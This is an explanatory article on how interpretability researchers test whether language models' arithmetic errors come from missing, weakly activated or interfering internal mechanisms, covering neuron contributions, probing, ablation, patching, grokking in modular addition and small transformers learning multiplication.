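# Missing or weakly activated mechanisms: how researchers explain language models' arithmetic failures

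## The two explanations and the tests that separate them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Given "226 - 68 =", a model that can subtract gives "158" the highest score. But language models also get many arithmetic problems wrong. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) starts from the fact that a model may solve a problem in one form and fail on an equivalent one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain why by studying which internal computations produce a network's outputs.

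One explanation is a missing mechanism: the trained weights contain no computation that would yield the correct answer, however strongly the existing parts activate. The other is a weakly activated mechanism: the weights contain the needed computation, but on this prompt its activations are too small for the answer to win. Naganna and his co-authors ask a close relative of this question, namely whether failures come from distinct circuits or from different activation states of a shared one. (A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task.)

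A missing computation calls for more training or another architecture, while a weak one might be strengthened by adjusting the model as it runs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, suspect that better arithmetic will need changes to training and architecture. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found sound components in models that failed, and raised accuracy by amplifying them.

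In most of the experiments, the model gives the result directly as its next token, with no written working. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) call this mental math in *All for One*.

### How a transformer answers "226 - 68 ="

Language models of this kind are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta publishes, has 32 layers. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, keeps whole numbers below 1,000 in one piece, so the prompt becomes four tokens: "226", "-", "68" and "=". Because the answer, "158", is also a single token, the model has one pass through its layers to finish the subtraction. The answer is read from the last position, which holds "=".

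At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. With the normalisation steps left out, a layer does this:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention consists of parallel units called heads and is the only component that moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

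Nikankin and colleagues traced how Llama 3 8B processes arithmetic problems of this form. The first MLP adds numerical features at the operand positions. For example, one of its neurons activates for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy information from the operand and operator positions to the last position. A head in layer 2 attends to the operator, one in layer 15 to the second operand, and one in layer 16 to the first. Six heads were enough for subtraction, but multiplication needed twenty. From layer 16 on, MLP neurons at the last position use this information to produce an answer. Some of these are what Nikankin and colleagues call heuristic neurons, none of which determines the answer alone. One in layer 24, for example, activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of numbers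 in that range.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) first presented the evidence that attention brings the operands and late MLPs produce the result, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sum, and measured how much the probabilities of the two results changed. MLPs around layer 20 had a large effect at the last position. Then they repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the attention blocks hardly changed, but the effect of those MLPs dropped sharply, presumably because they carry the result.

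Later work on other models is consistent with this. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 3B, the intermediate result of a longer expression became the top-ranked token only after an MLP block, somewhere between layers 16 and 27. When Mamidanna and colleagues forced all the computation in the later layers to take place at the last token, accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of mental math tasks.

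### What a neuron adds to an answer

A neuron is one unit of an MLP. On a given prompt, it has an activation, a number that depends on how well the incoming residual stream matches the neuron's input weights. The neuron multiplies its value vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each dot product is a token's logit, or raw score, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

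Since the model only adds and then takes dot products, the share of any set of neurons in the logit of an answer r is a plain sum:

C(r) = Σₙ aₙ (vₙ · uᵣ)

Here n runs over the neurons in the set, aₙ is the activation of neuron n on this prompt, vₙ is its value vector, and uᵣ is the output vector for token r (a column of the unembedding matrix). One unit of neuron n's activation adds vₙ · uᵣ to the logit of r. C(r) is the set's logit contribution.

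Training has fixed the two vectors, so only aₙ varies from prompt to prompt. Weak activation therefore means that the aₙ values are too small. A missing mechanism means that either the dot products for the answer in question are near zero or no neuron has input weights that respond to the right pattern.

The model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits, so the formula's sum is exact only up to that rescaling. The formula also counts only direct contributions, so C(r) understates the effect of neurons that write features for later layers to use. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of this kind that respond to a single operand.

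A single logit means little by itself, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, is more useful. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer such logit differences to probabilities because a component adds roughly the same amount to a logit difference whatever the other components do. In contrast, adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

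### What each explanation predicts

The margin depends on support for the wrong answer as well as the correct one, so another possible explanation is interference, in which a correct computation runs at normal strength but components that favour a wrong answer outweigh it. Rai and colleagues proposed this explanation for errors in closing parentheses in computer code, where faulty mechanisms in the model overshadow sound ones.

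Researchers have four kinds of test. They can measure activations and logit contributions; train a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from the model's activations; ablate a component, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average; and amplify a component or overwrite its activation with one from another run. On a failed sum the three explanations lead to different expectations:

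| Test | Weak activation | Missing mechanism | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure activations and contributions | Activations lower than on solved sums | Little contribution to the answer at any ordinary activation | Normal contribution to the answer, large contribution to a rival |
| Probe for the correct answer | Readable, perhaps faintly | Operands readable, answer not | Clearly readable |
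| Ablate components | Removing the answer's neurons lowers the margin further | Removing them changes little | Removing the rival's components restores the answer |
| Amplify or patch | Amplification restores the answer | Amplification fails; a patch works only if it brings the answer with it | Amplification restores the answer, and so does damping the rival |

### An example with three neurons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three neurons support the correct answer, 158, and have activations of 2, 1.5 and 1. They add 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to its logit per unit of activation, for a total of 2 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.8. The strongest rival is 168, the result of forgetting to borrow, and its logit is 3.0, which is 0.8 lower.

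The model could get the sum wrong in three ways. With weak activation, all three neurons activate half as strongly. With a missing mechanism, they activate as strongly as before, but the two strongest neurons add nothing for this particular answer. With interference, the three neurons do what they did on the solved sum, but other components raise the rival answer's score to 4.5.

| Case (invented numbers) | Logit of 158 | Logit of 168 | Margin | Margin after doubling the three activations |
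|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved sum | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.8 | +4.6 |
| Weak activation | 1.9 | 3.0 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Missing mechanism | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Interference | 3.8 | 4.5 | −0.7 | +3.1 |

Doubling identifies a missing mechanism, because in that case the answer rises only to 1.2 and still loses. It cannot distinguish weak activation from interference, because it repairs both. A paper that reports a successful amplification has therefore shown that something useful was present, but not that it was too weak.

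Returning each activation to its usual level on solved sums is a smaller intervention that does separate weak activation from interference. It raises the weak case from 1.9 to 3.8, which repairs it, but leaves the interference case unchanged because those activations were already normal. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applies a similar criterion to factual questions. It sets the support for the correct answer to a calibrated target and marks the failures in which the original wrong answer still leads. In most of the models, this repaired most failures, at least for the first token of the answer.

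Real networks are less clear-cut than the example. Even in the example, a multiplier of six would turn 0.6 into 3.6, and the correct answer would win although the mechanism is missing. An experimenter who allows any multiplier can repair almost any failure, so the design has to limit the multiplier. Rai and colleagues used values between 1.1 and 2.0.

The example also assumes that support for the rival answer stays fixed while support for 158 grows. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may well raise 168 together with 158, and if it raises both equally, multiplying its activation won't change the margin between them. Rai and colleagues found this to be common in their parentheses task. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, has a value vector that favours both the token for three closing parentheses and the token for four. When the code needs a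 single parenthesis, the same neuron has a negative activation, −1.04 on average, and so raises the token that its value vector pushes down. For a neuron like this, a higher activation doesn't always mean more support for the right answer, because the sign the activation needs depends on the prompt.

### Measuring and probing

Researchers need a baseline to call an activation low, and they usually use the sums that the model solves. Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. both searched for arithmetic neurons only on correctly solved prompts. This keeps out noise, but the search can miss a component that matters mainly on failures, for instance by supporting a wrong answer, so interference is harder to detect than weak activation.

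An earlier failure in the model may also cause a low activation. A late neuron's activation depends on the information that attention moves to the last position. If an attention head fails to copy one of the operands there, every downstream neuron may look weak even though the neurons work and only the connection that carries the operand is missing.

GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of Stolfo and colleagues' three-operand questions correctly, so they fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on a small set of such questions. It reached about 40% accuracy, and the strong effect of late MLPs at the last position emerged with this training. This fits the explanation that the mechanism was missing before training, though training could also have strengthened one that was already weakly present.

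Probing tests whether the correct answer is present in the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer and position to pick the correct result out of 1,000 possible numbers. It succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. On failed sums, probing is informative when the probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports such cases. One probe read the model's own output from the hidden state, another read the correct answer, and both worked even when the two differed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer found the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

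Such a result is evidence against a missing mechanism, but it does not show whether the correct answer was too weakly represented or a competing answer was too strong. Telling these apart requires following the answer from layer to layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did this for counting the characters in a word. The correct count was readable inside the model, but later layers increasingly suppressed it, and the last two accounted for most of the suppression. This pattern is closer to interference than to a weak signal.

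A failure is harder to interpret when the correct answer can't be decoded from the model's internal state. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined additions in which the model had to recall two facts and add them. When the model failed, the operands could be decoded clearly but the sum could not. The sum appeared among the top decoded numbers 10 to 16 times more often when the model was right, so the addition seems not to have happened on the failed prompts. But the same weights performed it on other prompts, and a mechanism that barely activates leaves as little trace as one that doesn't exist. Failing to decode the sum on one run therefore doesn't establish that the weights lack a mechanism for computing it.

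If the operands are readable, a sufficiently flexible probe may learn to do the sum itself, so its success reflects its own training rather than the model's computation. Researchers usually guard against this with a control. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, for example, compares three readers and a randomised baseline.

### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average over many prompts, because zero has no special meaning in the network, and a value that never occurs in normal operation may itself cause damage.

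Researchers also turn ablation round to test a whole circuit: they keep the circuit and replace everything else with averages. Nikankin and colleagues score the outcome as faithfulness,

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, c is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ stands for the model with every component replaced by its average. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. A high score is not the same as high accuracy. NL reaches 1 only when the correct answer is on top, so a circuit may score just under 1 on a prompt that it gets wrong. For a question about why sums fail by small margins, that is a real limitation.

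A drop in accuracy after removing a component is weak evidence that the component does arithmetic, unless the damage is specific to arithmetic. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* reports that removing attention in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B led to wrong answers in 95.7% of cases, compared with 42.2% for the next layer. The first layer presumably supplies something that all later layers need, rather than doing the arithmetic itself. Removal can also make a component look less important than it was, because other components sometimes compensate for its absence, a phenomenon known as self-repair.

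### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies activations from one run, the donor, into another, the target. *PatchLens* (2026) uses two landmarks as an example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the prompts.

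Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither implies the other. If an answer needs both of two components, restoring them one at a time in a failed run will reveal neither, but corrupting either one in a successful run will break the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one will recover the answer, but corrupting only one will have no effect.

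When researchers patch a failed sum, the donor is usually a run that got the answer right. They usually report a recovery rate, the share of failed prompts that the patch turns into correct answers. A high rate is the most direct evidence possible for the weak-activation explanation, but the donor's activations may carry the finished answer into the target. Naganna and colleagues therefore compare donors that solve the same sum with donors that solve a different one, and with patches to randomly chosen neurons.

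Recovery rates also don't show how close a failure was. In the three-neuron example, a patch that adds 0.9 to the correct answer repairs the interference case, which was 0.7 short, but leaves the weak case, which was 1.1 short, still wrong. Counting successes would suggest that the patch works only on the first kind of failure, even though it added the same amount in both cases. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure such as the margin when researchers are still looking for the important components.

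The margin can also mislead, especially in studies of errors, because it can grow when the correct answer's logit rises or when the rival's falls. In a failed run, the wrong answer has the highest logit, so any patch that damages the network indiscriminately tends to lower that logit and improve the margin. Reporting the two logits separately shows which one changed.

In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, subtracts it, or multiplies the output of selected components, as in the doubling above. No activations come from a solved version of the same sum, so steering cannot supply that sum's answer unless the experimenter chose the vector knowing it. A success is therefore better evidence that the model's weights already contained what was needed, although interference remains a possible explanation for the original failure.

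### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a_donor − a_target) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation and M is the measure, for instance the margin. The derivative ∂M/∂a, computed in the target run, is the rate at which M changes when a changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The method assumes that M keeps changing at this rate all the way from the target's activation to the donor's, although the true rate may vary.

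Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this estimate misses important components. First, the target may sit on a flat part of a curve, for example when an attention weight is already close to its maximum. The derivative, and therefore the estimate, is then near zero even if the real patch would change the output a lot. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects may have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in either one can make the estimate many times too small.

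Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the network's response after the patched component. Curvature at the component barely predicted the error. They compared estimates with exact patching in fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. None of the tasks involved adding numbers. The closest was comparing two numbers, so the figures do not apply directly to arithmetic neurons.

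The standard precaution is to use the estimate to select candidate neurons, then check them by exact patching. Naganna and colleagues took the 2,000 neurons per layer with the highest estimates, patched each one exactly, and kept the best 200. This check removes neurons whose estimates were too high, but it cannot recover any that ranked below 2,000th in their layer. A claim that some computation is absent is therefore weaker when it rests on this kind of search.

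All of these tests require reading a model's activations, and most require overwriting them mid-run. Companies that offer a model only through a chat window or programming interface do not normally give outsiders that access. The arithmetic studies therefore use Llama 3 in several sizes, Pythia and GPT-J, which are open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. The largest model Nikankin and colleagues tested was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024. Their findings do not describe every current system, and they apply least to systems that write out their working or pass the sum to a calculator.

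## A small model that had the algorithm while still failing

Researchers don't know in advance what a complete mechanism for arithmetic would look like in a large language model, so when the model gets a sum wrong, they can't easily tell whether it lacks one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this problem by training a network small enough to analyze completely. The network did badly on unseen sums for thousands of rounds of training, although a general method of addition was already forming in its weights.

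The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It received "a b =" and gave the answer at the last position. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training pairs, and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

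The model soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking."

### Adding numbers as angles

The finished network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network's embedding supplies the sine and cosine of this angle for both inputs, and the attention and MLP layers combine them through two identities from school trigonometry:

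cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The wrapping needs no extra step, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. These values give an angle of 102.9°, which is two units, so the answer is 2. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.62, and the others score below zero.

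With 113 candidates, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

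Nanda and colleagues checked this description by ablation. They measured the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. The finished network's loss was close to zero. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss was half that of the finished network. These results leave little doubt about what the complete mechanism is in this network.

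### Restricted loss and excluded loss

The researchers then used this knowledge to study earlier stages of training, computing the logits for all 12,769 pairs at each stage. For each candidate answer, the logits form a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, and a Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of regular waves. The angle algorithm uses only a few waves, at the key frequencies. Memorised answers lack this pattern, so they should be spread thinly over all the waves. The researchers could therefore remove either the algorithm's contribution or that of memorisation and see how well the network did with the other.

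To compute the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues set everything to zero except the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, then measured the loss again. A low value means the angle algorithm alone would give the right answers.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after only the key frequencies are deleted. Deleting them does little harm while the network answers from memory, but raises the loss once the network relies on the algorithm.

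The two measures divide the training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low, flat | High, flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary losses hardly moved. But the excluded loss rose, showing that the network increasingly used the angle algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss also began to fall. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the logits, accuracy on unseen pairs improved earlier than it did in the intact network, so for a time the network did better with most of the waves in its output removed.

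Weight decay probably drives the change. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises Varma and colleagues' explanation that the general circuit produces larger logits than the memorising one for the same size of weights. A network trained to keep its weights small therefore ends up with the general circuit and loses the memorised answers.

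Four more runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, and each run ended up with its own three or four key frequencies.

### Why the answers were wrong

Late in circuit formation, the failures look more like interference than weak activation, because deleting the competing material improved the answers without amplifying the algorithm. The formula also supports this reading. The algorithm's score depends only on a + b − c, so a memorised pair and an unseen pair with the same sum get the same support from it. To the extent that the unfinished circuit already followed the formula, it was no less active on the pairs that the network got wrong, and the difference came from what the memorised material added.

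Interference is only part of the explanation here, though, because the algorithm was still incomplete. The coefficients of the five cosine terms in the logits grew during training, so the algorithm was weaker on every pair than it would later become. This differs from a weakly activated mechanism, which is weak on particular prompts, because the weakness was in the weights and affected all prompts alike.

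Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It memorised its training pairs but never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that it never formed the circuit. Some small transformers trained on long multiplication also seem to fail because a mechanism is missing. It would have been hard to tell this network from the original one at epoch 5,000 by their answers alone, since both answered their training pairs correctly and did badly on the rest.

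### Later work on the three phases

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the same two measures to networks that learn other mathematical group operations and found the same order of events. Papers from 2026 differ more on when the algorithm appears and how well such measures detect it.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, places the start of the algorithm earlier in training. He trained networks with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97. As soon as a network reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs, he measured each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases (the positions of its waves), then replaced the neuron's weights with ideal waves of that frequency and phase. The idealised network answered 85.2% of the unseen pairs correctly, while the original answered 0.00% at the same point in training.

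Random guessing would have got about 1% right, so the real network was biased against the correct answers, which again fits interference. The bias is presumably because every training pair that shares one number with an unseen pair has a different sum, so whatever the network has memorised about either number favours a wrong answer.

However, Swaroop's procedure supplies part of the solution by imposing perfect waves and giving all neurons equal strength. The same procedure on random weights scored only about 1%, so the frequencies and phases must have come from training. The equal strengths mattered too. Across networks trained on data with up to 30% wrong answers, the idealised versions scored between 67% and 86% at the end of memorisation, but only between 37% and 63% when Swaroop kept the strengths and offsets that the real networks had learned. The networks had the components of the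 algorithm in poor proportion, so it would be too much to say that a working algorithm was merely hidden.

The networks trained on data with 30% wrong answers never learned to generalise. They finished training with 0.40% accuracy on unseen pairs, while their idealised versions reached 95.8%. Masking can therefore be permanent if the training data keep rewarding memorisation. These results cover one task and one simple architecture, and the extraction failed for networks with one of the five activation functions Swaroop tried.

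He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also divide grokking into three stages, but theirs are one of memorisation and two of generalisation. Weight decay prunes noise in the first generalisation stage and refines the waves in the second. In their account, frequencies compete within each neuron from the start, and the random initial weights largely determine which one dominates. A distorted version of this competition already occurs during memorisation, which would explain why Swaroop could find usable frequencies so early.

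Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found a task on which the measures give almost no advance sign of generalisation. Their network had to determine whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. They selected runs in which at least 5,000 epochs passed between memorisation and generalisation, and adapted the restricted loss to this task. In the four runs they checked, this loss stayed near chance level until about 50 epochs before the ordinary loss on unseen pairs began to fall.

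Training was changing in some way before then. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at a time and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early on, the shifts followed no pattern. From roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy, stronger weight decay consistently made it generalise sooner. But for most of that time the output contained no usable rule for an ablation to uncover, so the failures on this task look more like a missing mechanism than a masked one.

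A flat measure can also mean that the researcher is measuring in the wrong coordinates. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, showed this with multiplication modulo a prime, which turns into addition when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Sivasankar measured how many neurons shared the same dominant wave, first with the answers listed in order of these exponents and then in ordinary numerical order. In all 60 networks, the measure reached the threshold earlier with the exponent order. With the numerical order, it never stayed above the threshold for 500 steps in 9 of the 20 networks trained with the prime 97, although all of them learned the task.

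Sivasankar also withdrew his earlier claim that this kind of synchronisation causes grokking. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, so an early signal alone is not evidence of a circuit. This objection is weaker against the restricted loss, which tests whether part of the network's output gives correct answers, because memorising the training pairs would not produce correct answers on unseen pairs.

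### Why the test does not carry over to pretrained models

Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had the finished algorithm. They took the key frequencies from the fully trained network and looked for them in its earlier versions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures in this order. When a pretrained language model fails a sum, there is usually no later version that solves it and could show which parts to keep. Researchers can study the sums the model solves, but they then have to assume that the failed sums use the same mechanism, which is what they are trying to find out.

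Separating the algorithm from the memorised answers also relied on those answers being irregular. But the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B follow regular patterns whether they help or hurt, so a simple filter is unlikely to separate an algorithm from the mechanisms that compete with it.

It is also unclear whether memorised answers mask a general algorithm in language models. Nanda and colleagues trained another small transformer on ordinary five-digit addition. When it saw new random sums at every step, it did equally well on training and test sums throughout. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, it did well on the training sums first and on the test sums only later. A language model's training data probably lie somewhere between these extremes, with small sums repeated often and most large ones rare or absent.

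Nanda and colleagues describe the measures as specific to small networks on one task, and say the analysis took a lot of manual work. They suggest that mechanisms found in small models might still help researchers recognise parts of those mechanisms in larger ones. Some pretrained models have saved checkpoints, and Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia's to follow heuristic neurons as they appeared during training, but they had no complete formula, like the one for angles, to compare the neurons with.

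## Failures traced to a missing computation or connection

Comparing a network that never learns a task with one of the same size that does can show what the first one lacks. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for multiplication in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, from random weights on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers.

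One network trained in the standard way, on multiplication problems followed directly by their answers. It got about 1% of the answers completely right, and a larger network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

The other network trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included written working, with partial products and running totals. At each epoch, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. By then the network had to carry out the steps internally, and it got all 1,000 test products right.

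### What each digit of a product depends on

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from one column of digit products plus the carry from the column to its right. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. For column k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here sₖ is the sum of the column's products, rₖ₋₁ is the incoming carry and ĉₖ is the running sum. The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit cₖ, and the rest of it is the next carry rₖ. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, this gives:

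| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 47 × 36, the hundreds column contains only 4 × 3, but its answer digit also depends on the 7 and the 6. Changing 47 to 48 raises the running sum in the tens column from 49 to 52. The carry into the hundreds column then rises from 4 to 5, which changes the hundreds digit from 6 to 7 in the new product, 1,728.

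When both numbers have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on only one product of two digits. The next three digits to the left depend on 3, 6 and 10 such products, and the two leading digits depend on all 16. A network doesn't have to recompute these products for every digit, because each running sum contains everything the next column needs from the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for the running sums inside both networks.

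### What the failing network lacked

The researchers first changed one digit of a question at random and measured how much the logits of each answer digit moved, using 1,000 samples for every pair of positions. In the successful network, the answer digits responded to the question digits they depend on. In the failing network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond to the low-order digits of the question, although they depend on them.

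They also trained a linear probe to read the running sum from the residual stream in the second layer, between the attention heads and the MLP. The probe's error was much smaller in the successful network.

In the successful network, attention patterns show that each first-layer head attends to only two digits, usually one from each number, and stores information about their product at the current position. Second-layer heads retrieve this information later. For example, the answer's hundreds digit depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and the carry. At the position of b₂, one first-layer head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another attends to a₀ and b₂, so two of the three products are available there before the answer begins. When the network reaches the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to that position and to the others that hold the remaining products.

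The two networks also represent digits differently. In its last layer, the successful network represents digits as combinations of a few regular waves, as the modular addition network did with numbers. Six wave terms fit these representations with a median R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Bai and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the failing network.

Both networks write the answer from the units digit upwards. The failing one learned the units, tens and leading digits almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Once it had learned the others, these four were the only remaining source of error. The weights still received a training signal from them, but the loss stayed flat.

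The network had probably learned to approximate the middle digits, but not to compute them exactly. It got about 81% of individual digits right. If this figure covers only the eight digits of the answer, the network got the middle four right at least 62% of the time, even if it always got the other four right. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

### Training a network to keep a running sum

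If the running sum was what the failing network lacked, a network trained to keep one should succeed without any written working. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer. They trained each readout to give the running sum at every answer digit, and added its error to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_LM + λ · mean of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, zₖ is the readout at answer digit k, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this objective, the two-layer network got 99% of products right. It learned the outer digits first, then the middle ones, ending with the hundred-thousands digit.

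Its mechanism resembled that of the network trained on written working, with the same sparse attention to pairs of digits. But it also had a second-layer head that attended to all the relevant digits, so the two successful networks' solutions were not exactly the same. A network without the attention tree could therefore have had another way to multiply, and its poor answers are better evidence that it had none than its attention patterns are.

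### How strong the evidence for absence is

A linear probe looks for a single direction in the residual stream along which the running sum increases, so it may miss a number that is represented as a set of angles. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe designed for wave-like patterns read the numbers from the embeddings of several models almost perfectly, whereas earlier studies had strongly underestimated how precisely language models represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) therefore treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on what the model represents.

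This objection is weaker because the probe is not the only evidence. The same kind of probe worked in the successful network, which also represents digits as waves, and the digit swaps don't depend on a probe. If changing a digit of the question doesn't change the logits of an answer digit, the network isn't using that question digit to compute that answer digit, however it represents them.

The swaps don't rule out that the weights contained a connection too faint to measure. Researchers could test this directly by amplifying the second-layer heads in the failing network, or by devising a measure like the restricted loss that keeps only the part of the output that follows the multiplication formula.

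The course of training makes a faint connection unlikely, though. If the network had a weak version of the right computation, strengthening it slightly should have reduced the loss on the middle digits, and gradient descent makes this kind of small improvement. Yet accuracy stayed the same even after 60 epochs. In the modular addition network, the loss on unseen pairs was also flat while the general algorithm formed, but that network had already memorised its training pairs. The multiplication network got only about 1% of its training products right, so it had no memorised answers that could have masked a working algorithm.

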